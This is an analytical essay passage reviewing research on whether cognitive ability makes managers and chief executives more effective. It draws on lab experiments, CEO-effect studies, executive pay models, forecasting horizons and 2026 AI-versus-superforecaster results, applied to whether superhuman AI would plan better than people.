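The manager knew how each worker had done on similar problems beforehand, decided who worked on what, and could move people at any time. The manager's screen showed the lowest of the three scores but not which kind of problem it belonged to, so the manager had to ask. Workers got a flat fee however well the team did, so the manager couldn't motivate them with money. A round took about 15 minutes, including at most eight minutes of problem solving.

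Each manager led four different, randomly assigned teams. Weidmann and colleagues predicted each team's score from its members' results when working alone, and treated the difference between the actual and predicted scores as a sign of the manager's contribution. One team might beat its prediction by luck, but a manager whose four teams all did so probably improved their performance.

By this measure, a manager one SD better than average raised the team's score by 0.22 SD. The figure is 0.28 SD if it includes the manager's own problem solving. That is about as much as a team gains when its two workers' combined problem-solving skill is one SD higher (0.27 SD).

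Good managers kept better track of the work. Overall, 13% of teams finished with someone working on problems that could no longer raise the score, compared with 7% of teams under a manager one standard deviation above average. Good managers also matched people to the problems they were relatively best at, and their workers solved problems faster.

### People who wanted the job

Before the rounds began, everyone rated how much they wanted to be a manager. In 19 sessions a lottery chose the managers, and in the other 20 the people who wanted the job most got it. Teams led by these volunteers scored 0.13 SD lower than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery, or about 0.10 SD lower after adjusting for the team's abilities.

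The experiment gives decent evidence that wanting to manage is no sign of being better at it. Weidmann and colleagues write in their abstract that people who choose to manage do worse, which is too strong. If volunteers were just as good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the researchers randomised whole sessions but calculated the margin of error from individual teams.

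Volunteers tended to be overconfident, and the more extraverted among them did worse as managers. Similarly, in the executive assessments, social skill helped candidates get hired, but there was little sign that it helped them perform. If companies fill top posts from people who push for them, the average scores of company heads partly reflect who is ambitious.

### Which tests picked out good managers?

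Weidmann and colleagues gave participants three tests before they came to the laboratory. One used pattern puzzles to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Another measured economic decision-making skill, the ability to allocate resources well while handling a lot of numerical information. In the test of emotional perceptiveness, participants named the emotion in photographs of eyes.

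The table gives each test's correlation with managers' contributions in the laboratory. The last column, from a separate study of a grocery chain, shows how many SDs better a store manager performed for each extra SD on the test.

| Test | Managers chosen by lottery (90) | Managers who volunteered (96) | Store managers (94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 0.22 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Economic decision-making | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
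| Emotional perceptiveness | −0.02 | 0.19 | −0.15 |

Among managers chosen by lottery, no personality trait was a reliable predictor, and neither were age, sex or work experience.

The correlation of 0.22 for fluid intelligence is probably too low, because four short rounds measure a manager's skill badly. If the true spread in managers' effects is 0.22 SD, only about a fifth of the variation in their measured contributions reflects real differences. Correcting for that would raise the correlation to about 0.5, although with 90 managers the true figure could be far from this. Even at 0.5, a manager with one SD more fluid intelligence would add only about 0.1 SD to the team's score. The sample is also too small to show whether the benefit flattens among the most intelligent managers.

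The abstract of the study's 2024 version, *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, lists both economic decision-making skill and fluid intelligence as predictors of performance, while the 2026 abstract lists only decision-making skill. The July 2025 version still reports the laboratory finding for both predictors, but Weidmann and colleagues had added the grocery study, in which fluid intelligence did not predict performance.

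The laboratory results suggest that intelligence matters for managers, although someone who read only the published abstract could easily conclude that it doesn't. Across all 186 managers, performance correlated 0.25 with fluid intelligence and 0.16 with economic decision-making. The decision-making test also requires considerable numerical reasoning, so it partly measures cognitive ability. It may have predicted performance well among store managers because it resembles their work more closely than pattern puzzles do.

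### Better managers in grocery stores

The chain has 500 stores in one South American country, and its headquarters regularly moves managers between them, mainly to broaden the managers' experience. Weidmann and colleagues compared the same stores' sales under different managers between February 2020 and May 2022. Sales were 25% higher under a manager one standard deviation better than average, a difference of $4.1 million a year per store.

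That 25% is the return to everything about a manager that raised sales, rather than to cognitive ability specifically. A one-standard-deviation increase in economic decision-making skill went with only about 4.9% higher sales. For fluid intelligence, the margin of error includes anything from a moderate negative effect to a small positive one. The chain had already selected these managers, so range restriction may hide some of the benefit of ability.

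The 25% may itself be too high. Weidmann and colleagues used the same sales records to identify good managers and to measure how much sales rose when one arrived. If a manager happened to arrive just before a store's luck improved, they would have counted some of that luck as skill. It is reassuring that sales showed no sign of rising before managers moved, but headquarters didn't assign managers to stores at random.

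### How much does this resemble strategy?

The laboratory task is a short-term goal in Barak and Edelman's sense. The rules are fixed, the score is on the screen, no rival is trying to beat the team, and a manager can correct a bad decision within seconds. Someone planning a company's next ten years has none of these advantages. Running a store is closer to real business, but the chain's headquarters sets the strategy. Weidmann and colleagues deliberately studied middle managers and acknowledge that their task leaves out skills that depend on long relationships, such as resolving conflicts.

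They also looked up participants' careers on LinkedIn and found 73 of the managers. Those who scored one standard deviation higher in the laboratory received 0.16 more promotions a year, compared with an average of 0.25. This suggests that the task measures something employers value, at least early in a career, but it is evidence about who gets promoted, not about long-term results.

The laboratory results therefore suggest that leading people depends partly on reasoning, not only on charm and confidence, but they provide very little evidence on whether reasoning helps someone plan ten years ahead.

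### When the chief executive is in hospital

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) compared firms' results when their chief executive was in hospital with the same firms' results when the executive was well. Because the firm and the executive stay the same, it doesn't matter how they chose each other. The study covers 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012, and INSEAD, a business school where Bennedsen has taught, describes them as small and medium-sized.

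Chief executives' stays in hospital significantly affected profitability and investment. The effect was larger when the chief executive was young, and in growing firms, family-controlled firms and industries that rely heavily on skilled people. Other senior executives' hospital stays did not harm performance in the same way. A 2010 paper by the same researchers had found that profits also fell after the death of a chief executive or a chief executive's close relative, but not after the death of a board member.

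This is good evidence that chief executives matter in small and medium-sized firms, but it compares having one at work with not having one. A firm might suffer without its chief executive and still do no better under a smarter one. Hospital stays are also a poor test of strategy, since a sound ten-year plan should still work if the person who made it is away for a few weeks. The losses probably come mostly from decisions that couldn't wait.

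### How much of the "CEO effect" is luck?

Management researchers have tried to measure differences between chief executives by dividing up the variation in firms' profits. They first subtract the variation that the year, the industry and the firm can explain. They call any remaining systematic differences in profits between chief executives the CEO effect. Most estimates put it at around 15% of the total variation.

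Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that much of the measured CEO effect is chance. If a firm's yearly profits were throws of a die, the average of five throws under one CEO would still differ from the average of five under the next, and the method would count the difference as a CEO effect. Fitza replaced real profits with random numbers, kept everything else in the data the same, and still found a large CEO effect.

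Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the test on 3,627 American chief executives and then tried other methods. The table shows how much of the variation each analysis attributed to the executives.

| Analysis | Real profits | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, same method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
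| The same, adjusted for the number of chief executives | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation could clearly be distinguished from chance. Quigley and Graffin are more convincing on this point, because their multilevel model estimates almost no CEO effect in random numbers but a large one in real profits.

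But real luck can persist from year to year. A new chief executive may inherit a successful product or, like Mary Barra at General Motors, an expensive recall. Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whatever the method. Quigley and Graffin had already conceded that their model doesn't remove luck that lasts for a whole tenure, but they expected such luck to cancel out over many chief executives.

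Lasting luck would cancel out of an average, but the CEO effect measures spread, which luck increases. If differences in chief executives' skill gave profits a standard deviation of 3 points, and lasting luck independently added one of 4, the combined standard deviation would be 5 (the square root of 9 + 16). Skill would then account for only 9/25 of the measured effect. The multilevel estimate of 21.8% is therefore probably too high, though nobody knows by how much.

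Even if Fitza's low figure is right, differences between chief executives could be valuable. Return on assets in Quigley and Graffin's data has a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points. If chief executives account for 3.9% of the variation, one who is a standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 points a year, and at 21.8% the gain is about 3.6 points. If cognitive ability correlates with this contribution at 0.25, roughly its correlation with leadership in general, one more standard deviation of ability would add between 0.4 and 0.9 points a year. The Swedish results for company heads are consistent with the lower figure but not the higher one.

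In *CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025), Koren, Orban and colleagues used records of all Hungarian firms from 1992 to 2022 to compare real changes of chief executive with fake ones, which they assigned at random to firms whose leadership had not changed. Performance rises or falls by luck in both groups, so the difference between them is a better guide to the real effect. A chief executive better than the last one raised performance by 3%, and a worse one lowered it by 2%. But the study assumes that owners make the strategic decisions and chief executives make only operational ones, so we can learn little about strategy from these figures.

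Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, found that information about chief executives did little to improve predictions on data their models had not seen. *Contextualized CEO Effect* reports that adding text about executives' backgrounds and their firms to a model raised the variation explained by 3.54 percentage points. Chief executives could still matter a great deal even if nobody can predict which ones will do well, but if models predict this poorly, boards probably do too.

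### Why tiny differences in talent can bring huge pay

Suppose one candidate for chief executive would raise a firm's value by 0.1% more than another. The difference is worth $100 million to a firm worth $100 billion and $1 million to a firm worth $1 billion. The larger firm will outbid the smaller one, so the better candidate runs it and earns between $1 million and $100 million more than the other candidate.

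Terviö was the first to build an assignment model of chief executives' pay on this idea, in work that he circulated in 2003 and published in 2008. Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, developed it further. They rank firms by size and executives by talent, with n = 1 at the top of both lists. Competition puts executive n in charge of firm n. No firm wants to swap its executive for a slightly better one, so the extra pay at each rank must equal the extra value:

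w′(n) = C × S(n) × T′(n)

In this equation, w is pay, S is the firm's value, T is talent and C is how strongly talent affects value. A prime marks the change from one rank to the next. An executive's pay is the lowest-ranked executive's pay plus each increase up to that executive's rank. The increases are largest near the top because the firms there are largest.

To put numbers on this, Gabaix and Landier modelled how firm size and talent change with rank. Among the largest American firms, the value of the nth largest is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the largest is worth about 250 times as much as the 250th. For talent, they used a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of very high and very low values. For nearly all standard distributions, the gaps in talent between neighbouring ranks near the top follow a simple power of n. They chose the power that fits actual pay, which rises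 roughly with the cube root of firm size. The top executive therefore earns about 6.3 times (the cube root of 250) as much as the 250th.

The 250th firm was worth $25 billion, and the median pay among the 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.34 million. If the 250th firm could have the best chief executive for a year at no extra salary, its value would rise by

½ × (1 − 250^(−2/3)) × $8.34 million / $25 billion = 0.016%

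or about $4 million. So a difference in talent worth 0.016% of a firm's value is enough to explain a sixfold difference in pay.

Terviö's calculations, as Gabaix and Landier report them, show how such small differences add up. If the heads of the 1,000 largest firms in 1999 had all been only as talented as the least talented among them, the total loss would have been $25 billion to $37 billion. The 1,000 heads earned about $5 billion in total.

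### What the 0.016% assumes

The figure estimates how much better boards *expect* the top candidate to be, given what they can see, so it doesn't prove that nobody can run a large company much better than anyone else. If boards couldn't tell good candidates from bad ones, they would have no reason to pay more for the good ones, and the calculation would show no difference in talent, however large the real difference was. Gabaix and Landier say that the true spread of talent is "surely greater" than their estimate.

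The calculation also assumes that competition sets pay and that firms judge the value of talent correctly. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if a tenth of firms decide to pay twice as much as others of the same size, every chief executive's pay roughly doubles. Repeating the calculation would then give twice the difference in talent, although no executive's talent had changed.

The model can explain why American chief executives' pay and the value of large firms both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, found that pay also fell and recovered with firm value between 2007 and 2011. But the model doesn't explain why pay stayed flat from 1936 to 1970, or why Japanese pay didn't soar with share prices in the 1980s.

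The 0.016% is also the gain from a single year under the better executive, so a long tenure could be worth several times as much. Range restriction is extreme here because both executives run one of America's 250 largest companies, and the 250th-best has beaten nearly everyone else who might have wanted the job. Even within the model, the gap between the 1st and the 1,000th is about 2.6 times the gap between the 1st and the 250th, and the formula isn't meant for people far below the 1,000th.

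The model defines talent as whatever raises a firm's value, not as cognitive ability, so value rises in a straight line with talent by definition. The model therefore can't show whether each gain in cognitive ability adds less talent than the last, which is what Barak and Edelman need to know. The numbers do imply an upper limit on talent, but that limit applies to the executives boards can hire, not to the best decisions anyone could make.

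The $4 million is hard to reconcile with the larger estimates of the CEO effect. At a firm with $10 billion in assets, even an extra 1.5 percentage points of return would be worth $150 million a year. Perhaps most of the measured CEO effect is luck that persists, in which case a better chief executive of any kind adds little and Barak and Edelman's conclusion looks stronger. Or perhaps chief executives differ a lot but boards can't identify the better ones beforehand, which would weaken Barak and Edelman's footnote about pay.

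## Does unpredictability limit what a better strategist can gain?

Unpredictability limits what intelligence can add to long-term strategy, but probably less than Barak and Edelman suggest. They argue that the executives' scores are modest because even a brilliant forecaster's advantage over a simple rule of thumb generally shrinks the further ahead they look. In 2026, AI systems roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but there is hardly any evidence on how either would do over ten years. A strategist who can change course may also do well over ten years without predicting that far ahead.

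### How fast small errors grow

Weather forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere. Tiny errors in their starting picture grow until, a few weeks ahead, the forecast is no better than the average for the time of year. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to initial conditions, and it is the hallmark of a chaotic system. While the error is still small, it grows roughly exponentially:

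error after time t = initial error × exp(λt)

Here λ is the rate of growth. A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches the largest that the forecaster can tolerate, and solving for that moment gives the forecaster's horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

Suppose errors double every year, which makes λ equal to ln 2, or about 0.69. A forecaster whose initial error is an eighth of the tolerance can see three years ahead, because the error reaches the tolerance after three doublings. A rival whose initial error is a thousand times smaller can see ln(1,000)/0.69, or about ten, years further. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another ten years. Returns to accuracy diminish because each extra year of foresight requires twice the accuracy of the one before.

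| Time in which errors double | Extra foresight from a start 10 times better | 1,000 times better | A million times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 3 weeks | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |
| A month | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| A year | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| A decade | 33 years | 100 years | 199 years |

Ten more years of foresight is decisive if two firms are choosing between technologies that will pay off in eight years, and one can see thirteen years ahead while the other can see only three. It matters little to someone planning for the next century. Both firms forecast well one year ahead and are guessing at twenty, so the better forecaster's edge is largest in between. Barak and Edelman's conclusion holds only if ten-year strategies lie beyond the AI's forecasting horizon as well as ours. They don't estimate how fast forecasting errors grow in business or politics,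 and they say in a footnote that they don't mean chaos in the full formal sense.

The formula overstates the better forecaster's advantage because it assumes that all the error comes from the starting picture, when some comes from events nobody could have foreseen. Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of 100 and starts with one of 12.5, and that surprises add a new error of 1 each year on top of the doubling. The horizon is then 2.9 years. A thousandfold better starting picture extends it to 6.6 years, compared with 13 without surprises, and a perfect one extends it only to 6.7. If surprises matter this much in business, Barak and Edelman are right that beyond some point no amount of intelligence helps anyone to forecast.

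### How far ahead people can see

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run forecasting tournaments since the 1980s. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that experts' accuracy in the early research fell towards chance as forecasts reached about five years ahead. In a later tournament, the most accurate participants, or "superforecasters", predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than ordinary participants predicted events 100 days ahead. So skill can let a person forecast much further ahead, but still well short of ten years.

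Barak and Edelman cite Tetlock's advice to forecasters not to waste effort on questions they can answer with a rule of thumb or on questions no one can answer. Effort is worthwhile in the "Goldilocks zone" between them. They think long-term strategy lies beyond this zone, and the five-year limit on human forecasts of world politics supports their view. But that limit reflects what people managed with the methods they had, and weather forecasters can now predict further ahead because they have better models and more data.

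### AI systems and expert forecasters in 2026

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public on 200 questions about future events. The measure was the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters' median forecasts scored 0.096, the public's median forecasts scored 0.121, and the best model scored 0.122.

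In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Its earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected this for November.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty between two sets of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, which isn't how they normally work. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is fair.

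Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids both problems by giving its professional forecasters and the AI systems the same new questions and hiding the professionals' answers from the AI. The professionals can discuss the questions with one another. The score compares the probabilities that each team gave the actual outcomes. A score of −10 means the team of the ten best AI systems gave the actual outcome a probability about 10% lower than the professionals did, on a geometric average. The table's scores are from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

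| Season | AI team's score against the professionals | AI team's probability for the actual outcome, compared with the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The gaps in the two 2026 seasons are too small to distinguish from chance. The best individuals are still human, since four of the ten professionals beat every AI system in the summer.

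It is somewhat surprising that language models have only drawn level with good human forecasters. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, points out that they can now solve important open problems in mathematics and do research in half an hour that would take a skilled forecaster a week. Barak and Edelman would expect a tie if chance limits accuracy and the best people are already close to that limit. But the AI systems were far behind a year earlier, so they may just be passing through the human level as they improve. It would be much better evidence of a limit if they stayed level with the professionals for several years while improving at everything else.

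Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price acts as a probability, provide another hint of such a limit. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, found that 442 of 527 entries did worse than the market price that the benchmark supplied with each question. None demonstrably beat that price after correcting for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

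### Does the AI's edge shrink further ahead?

Nobody can say yet, because AI systems have no clear edge over the best people even on short-range questions, and the long-range questions haven't resolved. ForecastBench collects eight forecasts on each question it builds from a dataset, at horizons from a week to ten years. The 2024 comparison with human forecasters went up to 180 days. The three-year forecasts from that round come due in July 2027 and the ten-year forecasts in July 2034. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also notes that the results so far come mostly from short-range questions with plenty of data.

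Whether a better forecasting model loses its lead at longer horizons varies with the subject. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) fits Barak and Edelman's account. When predicting solar and wind power an hour ahead, large pretrained models made errors nearly half the size of older neural networks', but their lead narrowed noticeably at 24 hours. *Forecasting Revenue with its Customer-Base Drivers* (2026) found a different pattern in sales forecasts for 966 companies, where the most accurate model kept its lead from one quarter ahead to four and one of its rivals got worse faster. The difference isn't very surprising, because wind and sunshine depend on a chaotic atmosphere, while sales depend partly on customers' habits. A company's strategy probably depends on both kinds of factors.

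In prediction markets, by contrast, an AI's edge seems to be larger when it forecasts further ahead. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on 1,367 events and found that several beat the market price when they forecast well in advance. The market did better in the final hours, because traders reacted faster to news. This is only weak evidence against the idea that an AI's edge must shrink as it forecasts further ahead, because about 76% of the events were in sports, and predicting a game is very different from planning a company's next decade.

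The models in that study also saw the current market price, so they could start from the crowd's judgement and improve on it. Language models do much worse without the price. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared each model with the market price on the date its training data ended, and the models' Brier scores were 1.61 to 2.64 times as high as the market's. Dominus reports that, without the price, ForecastBench's own test models score 51.5 on a 100-point index where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price they score 68.1, but repeating the price would score 70.9.

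### Kosoy's objection and Barak's reply

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a discussion of the essay that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. In many chaotic systems that stay within fixed bounds, knowledge of the starting state eventually becomes useless because the probabilities settle into the same fixed distribution from any starting point, just as the best forecast for a distant July day is the July average. But resources and technology haven't settled in this way. They are still growing and are nowhere near their physical limits, so Kosoy sees plenty of room for an AI to plan further ahead than people can.

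Barak replied that the future can be split into a predictable part, such as steady growth, which a fairly simple rule captures, and a chaotic part, which amounts to noise in the long run. Noise harms complicated rules more than simple ones, so over long periods the simple rule provides most of the predictive power.

The claim about complicated rules has a basis in mathematics. Suppose a decision depends on 101 yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no, and a planner has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. A rule that follows the majority of the facts will still give the right answer about 94% of the time, while one that depends on whether the number of yeses is odd will do so only 56% of the time. Chess-like strategies, which depend entirely on an exact sequence of moves, are fragile in the same way.

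This is a good argument against intricate plans, but it doesn't show that intelligence is useless for long-term planning, because a clever strategist can also pick a better simple plan. The right simple rule isn't always obvious, either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted AI systems' scores on tests such as the MATH benchmark between 2021 and 2023. Both groups badly underestimated progress. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated it. Knowing the field therefore helped even though technology was growing steadily.

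Forecasting growth is also different from changing it. If everyone knows that an industry grows by 3% a year, nobody gains an edge from predicting that. But a firm that finds a way to grow by 5% a year will, after 20 years, be almost 50% larger than a rival that started at the same size and grew at 3%. An early lead fades in a system that settles into a fixed distribution, but it can compound in a growing one, and Barak's reply doesn't address this.

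Kosoy wasn't convinced by the reply either, arguing that slow and fast processes are linked, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to what to do now. For example, a company confident that a population will age over 30 years could decide which clinics to build this year without predicting what happens in between.

### Being one step ahead

Another critic of the essay argued that a planner often needs to predict only slightly further ahead than a rival to win everything at stake. If an army can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy, it can choose when to attack. Under the horizon formula, that extra day may require much more accurate measurements, but the formula doesn't measure how much the day is worth.

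Small advantages in prediction can also add up. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. That is growth of about 5% a day, which requires a long run of good short-term bets rather than a view of the distant future. Nobody can sustain that rate for long, because a trader can win only what others stake. Still, someone who grows rich or powerful through short-range predictions is in a much better position ten years later, no matter how unpredictable those years were.

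Barak and Edelman can answer that people will have short-range AI forecasters too, and that neither side will gain an advantage if both have similar tools. That seems right, but if one side's tools are slightly better, even a small difference in foresight can decide who wins a contest with a single prize. Their argument about chaos doesn't rule this out, because it concerns predictions about the distant future, while this advantage comes from short-range forecasts.

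### Steering instead of predicting

People often carry out long projects without predicting every detail in advance. They watch what happens and adjust, as a driver does on a motorway.

Suppose a company's deviation from its plan doubles every year, so that without correction it is 1,024 times as large after ten years. A manager who removes 40% of the deviation at each annual review ends up with about six times the original deviation, while one who removes 60% ends up with about a tenth of it. A moderate difference in skill separates success from failure here, even though neither manager predicts anything. Improving further, from 60% to 80%, would make little practical difference, so returns to skill can diminish in correcting deviations too, but not because the future is unpredictable.

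Correcting course more often also helps. If the deviation doubles every month, it grows 4,096-fold between a board's annual strategy reviews, but only about 2% between an AI's daily corrections. The AI would have this advantage even if it predicted no better than the board.

A firm can also do without prediction by keeping its options open. Suppose one of two markets will be worth 100 to the firm and the other nothing, and nobody can tell which. Choosing now brings 50 on average. If the firm can pay 10 to keep a foothold in both until the answer is clear, it gets 90. It still has to notice the option and recognise when to use it. De Neufville makes the related point that a single probability is of little use to people making decisions. They need to know what would make the outcome more or less likely, and to explore many alternatives. An AI can do this far more cheaply than a panel of experts.

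Steering partly supports Barak and Edelman's argument. If managers can check each correction against something visible, such as market share, making the correction is a short-term task in their sense, and a human executive with AI advisers can do it. Barak suggested calling a strategy purely long-term only if progress on short-term measures can't explain it, and a steered strategy usually wouldn't qualify. So steering is a good reason to think intelligence is valuable in long projects, but a weaker reason to think an AI in charge would beat people who use AI. The AI would gain most where human approval takes too long. Steering doesn't help with irreversible decisions, such as starting a war or selling a company, so the limits on prediction apply to those in full.

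### Does chaos explain who becomes a chief executive?

If planning horizons explained the Swedish scores, jobs with shorter horizons should attract people with higher scores. In the records that Adams and colleagues used, doctors fit this pattern, but engineers and finance professionals don't. Engineers, Barak and Edelman's main example of people with short-term goals, score about the same as the heads of the largest firms. Finance professionals score lower than both, although many see the results of their decisions within weeks or months.

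In Barak and Edelman's table, the heads of larger firms have higher average scores, which is the opposite of what their argument implies. They count a goal as more long-term if it involves more time, complexity and people, and by that standard a large firm is harder to plan for than a small one. Larger firms pay more and have more candidates to choose from, which is surely part of the reason for the higher scores. But if pay and competition can outweigh the planning horizon among company heads, the doctors' lead can be explained just as easily by other differences between jobs, such as medical schools having admitted students on their grades.

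Chief executives also spend much of their time on decisions with quick results, such as hiring, negotiating and dealing with emergencies. Barak and Edelman's own account implies that ability should help with these decisions. Companies would therefore still have a reason to want clever chief executives even if chaos made ten-year plans worthless.

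## Do findings about humans carry over to minds far outside the human range?

Data on human executives can't show how well a mind far outside the human range would run a company. A straight line and a curve that levels off fit the data about equally well, but only the line predicts that performance would keep rising with ability for a superhuman AI. People who take a position have to rely on other arguments, mostly about computation and human evolution. An AI might also beat human executives through speed or coordination, which no test of individual reasoning measures.

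### How a small correlation can hide a large effect

Suppose a city's bicycle couriers all ride at nearly the same speed, averaging 15 miles an hour with an SD of 0.5. A ten-mile delivery takes about 40 minutes of riding, and a courier who is one SD faster than average saves 1.3 minutes. Delays at traffic lights vary much more, with an SD of 5 minutes. Speed therefore correlates with quick delivery at only about 0.26 and accounts for 7% of the variance in delivery time. But a motorcyclist at 45 miles an hour would cover the ten miles in 13 minutes, saving almost 27 minutes.

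The correlation is low because the couriers' speeds are so similar. On a straight line,

correlation = effect of one unit of the trait × SD of the trait / SD of the outcome

If the couriers' speeds varied half as much, the correlation would roughly halve, although each extra mile an hour would save as much time as before.

Some commenters on Barak and Edelman's essay think even exceptional people plan only slightly better than average, relative to what is possible. On this view, luck and other traits decide which people succeed, and an AI could still plan far better than all of them. Similarly, according to an argument published on Econlib, human intelligence varies with brain size, and a mind with ten times as many neurons as a human would be far outside the observed range.

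The courier example also shows why extrapolation is risky. The motorcyclist is 60 SDs faster than the average cyclist, so linear extrapolation predicts a saving of 80 minutes on a 40-minute ride, which is impossible.

### Extending the line beyond human ability

If the relationship between ability and performance is linear, the leadership studies' typical correlation of 0.25 means that each extra SD of ability adds a quarter of an SD of performance. The top one in 10,000 leaders average 3.96 SD above the mean in performance, as in the earlier calculation of leaders' expected IQs. To match them, someone who was average in every other respect would need about 16 SD of extra ability (3.96 / 0.25), which is an IQ of nearly 340. The most intelligent of eight billion people would be only about 6.3 SD above the mean, with an IQ of about 195.

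This seems to favour Barak and Edelman, because it takes an enormous amount of ability to replace everything else a top leader has. But an AI might not be average in other respects. If it matched a typical top leader's drive, experience and connections, it would outperform that leader as soon as it had more ability. With 16 SD more ability, it would be four SD ahead in performance, about as far as the leader is ahead of an average person.

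Now suppose the line is straight up to an IQ of 145 and then bends, so that each further SD of ability adds half as much as the one before. The table shows the performance each version of the line predicts for someone average in every other respect.

| IQ | Ability, SDs above the mean | Performance on the straight line | Performance on the levelling curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 115 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
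| 145 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 160 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 190 | 6 | 1.50 | 0.97 |
| 340 | 16 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

On the levelling curve, ability above an IQ of 145 adds at most a quarter of an SD of performance, and a mind with an IQ of 340 would outperform about 84% of people. On the straight line, the same mind would outperform all but about one person in 30,000.

Human data can hardly distinguish the two versions. Most people with IQs above 145 are only slightly above it, so the two versions predict average performances for them that differ by 0.03 SD. To detect a difference that small, researchers would need more than 4,000 such people, all in leadership jobs and all with perfectly measured performance. They would have to test about three million people to find that many. The Swedish records contain only 148 heads of large firms.

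The data can still test claims about the range they cover. For example, Brown and colleagues did not find the supposed threshold at an IQ of 120. Swedish appointments rise more slowly with ability near the top of the range, which is some reason to expect a flatter line further out, though this finding concerns appointment, not performance. Neither result helps much in choosing between the last two columns of the table.

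### Why IQ units stop working

An IQ score is mainly a rank, not an amount of intelligence in the way that height is an amount of length. A score of 145 means that a person did better than about 99.87% of people. A score of 340 would mean being the best of more than 10^50 people, so no one could calibrate a test for it. We also don't know whether doubling an AI's computing power would add one SD or ten, so the "16 SD" in the calculation doesn't correspond to any particular machine.

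Even an IQ score within the human range means something different for an AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that scores on IQ puzzles correlate with wider abilities in humans at most. Language models can already beat the human average on such tests, but this doesn't show that they have the other abilities a person with the same score would have. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman skill at some tasks with errors that few people would make. They also doubt that any single scale of general intelligence can avoid arbitrary choices about how much weight to give each task. An AI that scored 145 could therefore be a much worse executive than a person with that score, or a much better one.

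Kosoy thinks that even among people, IQ stops being a useful measure above some point because different people are strong in different domains. Company heads with moderate scores may therefore still have exceptional business sense. Barak replied that talent for leadership exists but has to fit the situation. Abraham Lincoln, for example, suited the crisis he faced but might not have handled the Cold War as well. Kosoy answered that the same is true of mathematicians, who can prove one brilliant theorem and get nowhere with the next problem, but that a large enough gap in talent still produces lopsided results.

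Kosoy's explanation is plausible and fits the evidence that persistence and execution matter in buyouts. But it weakens the case for a superhuman AI executive. If IQ doesn't measure what makes a great leader, an AI that is superhuman at the kind of reasoning IQ tests measure may have no more of that quality than people do.

### Have humans already passed the only threshold?

Barak and Edelman give a theoretical reason to doubt that superhuman minds would be different in kind from human ones. Some simple machines, such as the circuit in a vending machine, can carry out only a limited set of calculations. But a machine above a certain threshold of complexity is *universal*, meaning that with enough time and memory it can calculate anything that any other computer can. The threshold is surprisingly low. A grid of cells that each follow a simple rule about their neighbours can simulate any computer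 if the grid is big enough. Above the threshold, a machine is limited by the resources of the whole system, not by the complexity of any one part.

Barak and Edelman think humans, unlike other animals, passed a similar threshold. Since the invention of language, they argue, individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck for human achievement. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he could build on more earlier work, not because he was cleverer. They roughly estimate that the scientific revolution increased economic output 10,000-fold, although people still had the same brains as hunter-gatherers. Barak accepted in the discussion that something new might happen at the equivalent of an IQ of 1,000, but said there was no evidence for it.

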